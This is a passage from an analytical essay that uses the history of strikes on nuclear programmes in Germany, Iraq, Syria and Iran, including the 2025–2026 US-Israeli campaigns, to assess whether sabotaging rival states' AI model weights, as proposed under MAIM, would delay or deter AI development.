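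Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need about nine to twelve, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report. The strikes therefore added between three and nine months, or six if one compares the midpoints. That is about as long as the rebuild delay that Delaney's analysis of MAIM requires.

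Estimates of Iran's setback range from months to years, probably in part because they measure different things. Replacing three industrial plants could take years, but making one bomb would take much less time because Iran may still have most of the uranium it had already enriched.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a far larger campaign whose first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Reuters journalists Slattery, Landay and Banco reported that after two months of war, American intelligence still thought Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb, the same estimate as the previous summer. By that estimate, the new strikes had not added to the delay. Most of them had hit conventional military targets, although Israel had also bombed several significant nuclear sites.

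The unchanged estimate also means that Iran had not made up the lost time after ten months. The estimate is of how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, so it doesn't shrink just because time passes. A six-month setback can last for years if the target doesn't start rebuilding. Iran may have held off because it feared another attack, lacked the equipment, or was fighting a war, and the estimate doesn't show which.

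In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end their war, and for a few weeks force seemed to have produced a bargain. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, expected inspections to go ahead, Reuters reported in *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But the ceasefire collapsed in July. Later that month, American intelligence analysts judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position and that the two countries were stuck between peace and war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

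Iran's highly enriched uranium is still missing. The IAEA estimates that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60% before the first strikes, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), much of it is probably in tunnels near Isfahan, in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and American intelligence reportedly believes that Iranians can still reach it through a narrow opening.

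The attacks have also left Iran's opponents knowing less about its nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a further enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that morning. Seventeen months later, the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November, Iran said it would keep inspectors out of the bombed sites until the war ended permanently.

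It is unclear whether Iran has become more determined to build a bomb. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*, a second-hand account, reported that by June 2026 Western officials thought a secret attempt more likely than before the first strikes. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) also suggested that Iran's case for a weapon might be growing, and pointed to Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site that Trump has threatened to strike. In November, a former adviser to the supreme leader refused to give up Iran's 60%-enriched uranium and raised the possibility of enriching to 90%, supposedly for propulsion. But Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?* reported no verified evidence that Iran had moved closer to a bomb since the inspections stopped.

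As of early December 2026, Iran had lost most of its known enrichment capacity and some months of progress, but had not agreed to give up enrichment. That is roughly what the critics of MAIM would predict. It does not show that Iran has decided to build a bomb, and the secrecy that followed the attacks makes it hard to find out whether it has.

### Striking again and again

The earliest nuclear sabotage was a series of attacks. During the Second World War, Germany's nuclear programme needed heavy water for its planned reactor, a rare form of water which Germany got from a single plant in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs damaged it the following winter, and in November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, which set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to move the remaining heavy water home in 1944, saboteurs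 sank the ferry carrying it.

The Allies had to change their method each time, but they could continue because Germany had nowhere else to get heavy water. The attacks did not persuade the Germans to stop, and they kept repairing the plant until they decided to move the work. Germany was never close to a bomb, so the campaign may have made little difference to the result.

Iraq is a more encouraging example for supporters of MAIM. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors dismantled what was left of its nuclear programme. The United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment site in 1993 to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors, and it and Britain bombed the country again in 1998. Iraq never rebuilt the programme. This resembles what Hendrycks and Khoja hope for, since the attacks supported an inspection system instead of replacing it. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under severe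 sanctions, conditions that nobody could impose on the United States or China.

Some Israeli strategists have made repeated attacks a policy. In a 2014 article, Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir described Israel's approach to the armed groups Hamas and Hezbollah as "mowing the grass". Israel used force from time to time to weaken the groups militarily and gain a period of quiet, knowing that it would probably have to do so again. It did not expect to defeat them for good or to reach a settlement with them. Applied to a nuclear programme, the policy would mean bombing whatever the state rebuilds.

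A policy of repeated strikes can work even if the target never changes its mind. The prospect of another strike may discourage some rebuilding, but the attacker has to sustain the policy indefinitely. The Belfer Center brief doubted in 2011 that repeated strikes on nuclear programmes could be a lasting solution, and warned that attacks drive programmes underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

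The war with Iran shows how much attacking a nuclear programme can harm the attacker. By November 2026, the US Department of Defense estimated that it had spent $48.3 billion. Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, causing a worldwide fuel crisis. The war was also using up American military stocks and political support, according to *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026), and it contributed to the Republican Party's loss of Congress. The United States had other aims besides stopping a bomb, so this harm did not come from periodic strikes alone. But limited strikes can lead to a war like this one if the target retaliates.

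Repeating a cyberattack on model weights would cost far less than repeating an air strike, but the attacker would probably lose the access it needs. An air force can bomb the same building twice, and is limited instead by munitions, money and public patience. The nuclear cases are therefore a poor guide to how often a state could destroy a rival's weights. They are better evidence of how a target behaves when it expects more attacks. Iran has responded by hiding parts of its programme and digging deeper underground.

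### Delay, restraint and the example to others

An attack on a nuclear programme can delay it, deter the state from resuming it, or deter other states from starting one. People who call an attack a success often mean only that it delayed the programme.

| Case | Was the programme delayed? | Did the state resume? | What complicates the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Yes, but by a disputed amount | Yes, secretly and with more effort | Iraq was also at war with Iran |
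| Syria, 2007 | Yes, apparently for good | Not as far as anyone knows | Civil war began four years later |
| Iran, Stuxnet | By two years at most | Yes, and it expanded | Iran didn't know about the attack at first |
| Iran since June 2025 | By about 3–9 months, in American estimates | Unknown | Inspectors have no access and the war continues |

All four attacks probably caused some delay. Only Syria seems to have given up, and it had the least to rebuild with. Braut-Hegghammer expects this pattern. States with very little nuclear infrastructure may decide that starting again is too expensive. States part of the way to producing their own nuclear material may go either way, since an attack makes a bomb more expensive but also more desirable. States that have mastered the whole process can rebuild fastest, and their officials and scientists have a career interest in continuing, so an attack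 may make them hurry.

A country with a leading AI industry belongs at the advanced end of this range. If it lost only its model weights, it would lose much less of what it needs than Iraq or Syria did. Its companies and ministries would also have strong reasons to restore what they lost.

The effect on other states is hardest to judge, because governments don't announce that fear of attack kept them from starting a programme. The visible evidence for deterrence is discouraging. Syria began building a reactor after Iraq's had been attacked. Fuhrmann and Kreps think Iran probably learned from the same cases to spread its facilities over many sites, and Iran kept one of its enrichment plants secret until 2009. Other governments may have noticed that the states whose programmes were attacked did not yet have the bomb, and may have concluded that they should hide the work and finish quickly.

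The equivalent lesson for AI would be to disperse models and keep backups before a rival attacks anyone. After destroying one country's weights, an attacker could expect every other developer to check its own copies the next day.

### Copies of weights and stocks of uranium

An AI model's weights are harder to destroy than uranium because their owner can copy them. Iran had only one stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and the United States and Israel still failed to eliminate it in two campaigns. An attacker would have even less reason to be confident of destroying a model with hidden copies.

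Because models can be copied, an attacker would also be less certain how long a rebuild would take. After the 2025 strikes, American analysts could at least count the ruined plants. An attacker who had deleted a model from a rival's servers might not learn for months that an offline copy had survived. In the meantime, the attacker could see no visible activity at the laboratory and wrongly conclude that the rival had been deterred.

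Destroying weights would also differ from the attacks on Iran, which wrecked enrichment plants but left much of the enriched uranium. It would remove the finished model but leave the means of training another. A state that lost its last copy would be worse off than Iran in one way, since Iran may be able to make a bomb from uranium it already has. But that state could start training a replacement immediately, while Iran would first have to repair or build an enrichment plant. Overall, this difference makes weights a less promising target.

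### The pace of AI

The speed of AI development affects the comparison in two opposite ways.

The months Iran lost probably mattered less to it than they would to a state in an AI race. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the 1960s, so Iran was not competing to get a bomb first. A bomb that arrived a year late would have protected the Iranian government about as well as one that arrived on time. Iraq was in a similar position in the 1980s. In a close AI race, however, six months may decide who comes first. The nuclear cases could therefore understate how much the threat of a short delay would worry a state's leaders, and this is the best reply to the nuclear evidence for those who think a setback of months is enough to deter.

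But nuclear programmes were also delayed long enough for other events to end them. Iraq was still working on its slower route when it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. Syria fell into civil war before it could plausibly have built another reactor. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a war, a revolution or a change of leader will end a programme. The chance that this happens during a ten-year delay is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. During a four-month delay it is only about 3.5%, so an attacker that gains a few months can't count on such an event.

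### Commercial projects

Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes in these cases, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and sell access to it. This might make AI projects easier to deter, because investors and insurers can withdraw without anyone having to admit that the government has yielded. Outside partners also withdrew after some of the attacks on nuclear sites. France stopped helping Iraq after 1981. West German companies had been building a nuclear power station at Bushehr, in Iran, but did not return after Iraq bombed it repeatedly in the 1980s, and Iran had to finish it with Russian help.

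Fuhrmann and Kreps count this reluctance among suppliers as an indirect benefit of attacking. They expected this effect to be weaker against Iran in 2012, because Iran depended less on foreign help by then and had the skilled people to rebuild. The same reasoning applies more strongly to the United States and China. American companies rely on foreign chip factories, but it is hard to imagine those factories refusing orders from their biggest customers because an attacker had deleted a model.

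Commerce makes an AI project more resilient in other respects. A leading developer has customers who want the service restored, and its country has other companies with models nearly as good, whereas Iraq and Syria each had one crucial facility.

Iraq's nuclear work lacked direction until the Israeli raid on Osirak gave the country's leaders a reason to organise a serious weapons programme. An attack on AI could have a similar effect, because governments still leave much of its development to companies, which have commercial aims and answer to shareholders. If a foreign state destroyed a company's model, the company's own government might take over the work, fund it without regard to profit and turn it towards military use. The attackers would then face a more dangerous project than the one they had set back. This depends on how close the government already was to taking control, but on balance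 the commercial character of AI seems to weaken the case for attacking it.

### Nuclear-armed targets

Almost every attack on a nuclear facility has hit a country without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann mentions one exception, Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Israel's Dimona reactor, but the missiles came nowhere near it. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, but did not go ahead. The leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, so a physical attack on their AI projects is much less plausible than the attacks on Iraq and Iran were.

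In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a study of attacks up to 2000, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. How threatened they felt mattered more, and they would accept serious consequences if the danger seemed great enough. Supporters of MAIM could reasonably say that a rival's ASI would frighten a state more than a rival's bomb. But the retaliation in those cases would have come from countries such as Iraq, so the finding may not extend to an attack that could end in nuclear war.

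A nuclear-armed target might be easier to influence in one respect. An attack gives a state like Iran a new reason to want a bomb, which is to prevent the next attack. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons to protect them, so losing a model wouldn't convince them that they needed AGI to survive an ordinary war. They could stop safely, which Iran perhaps could not. This advantage disappears if their leaders believe that a rival's ASI could make their nuclear weapons useless, because they would then want AGI for the same reason that Iran might want a bomb.
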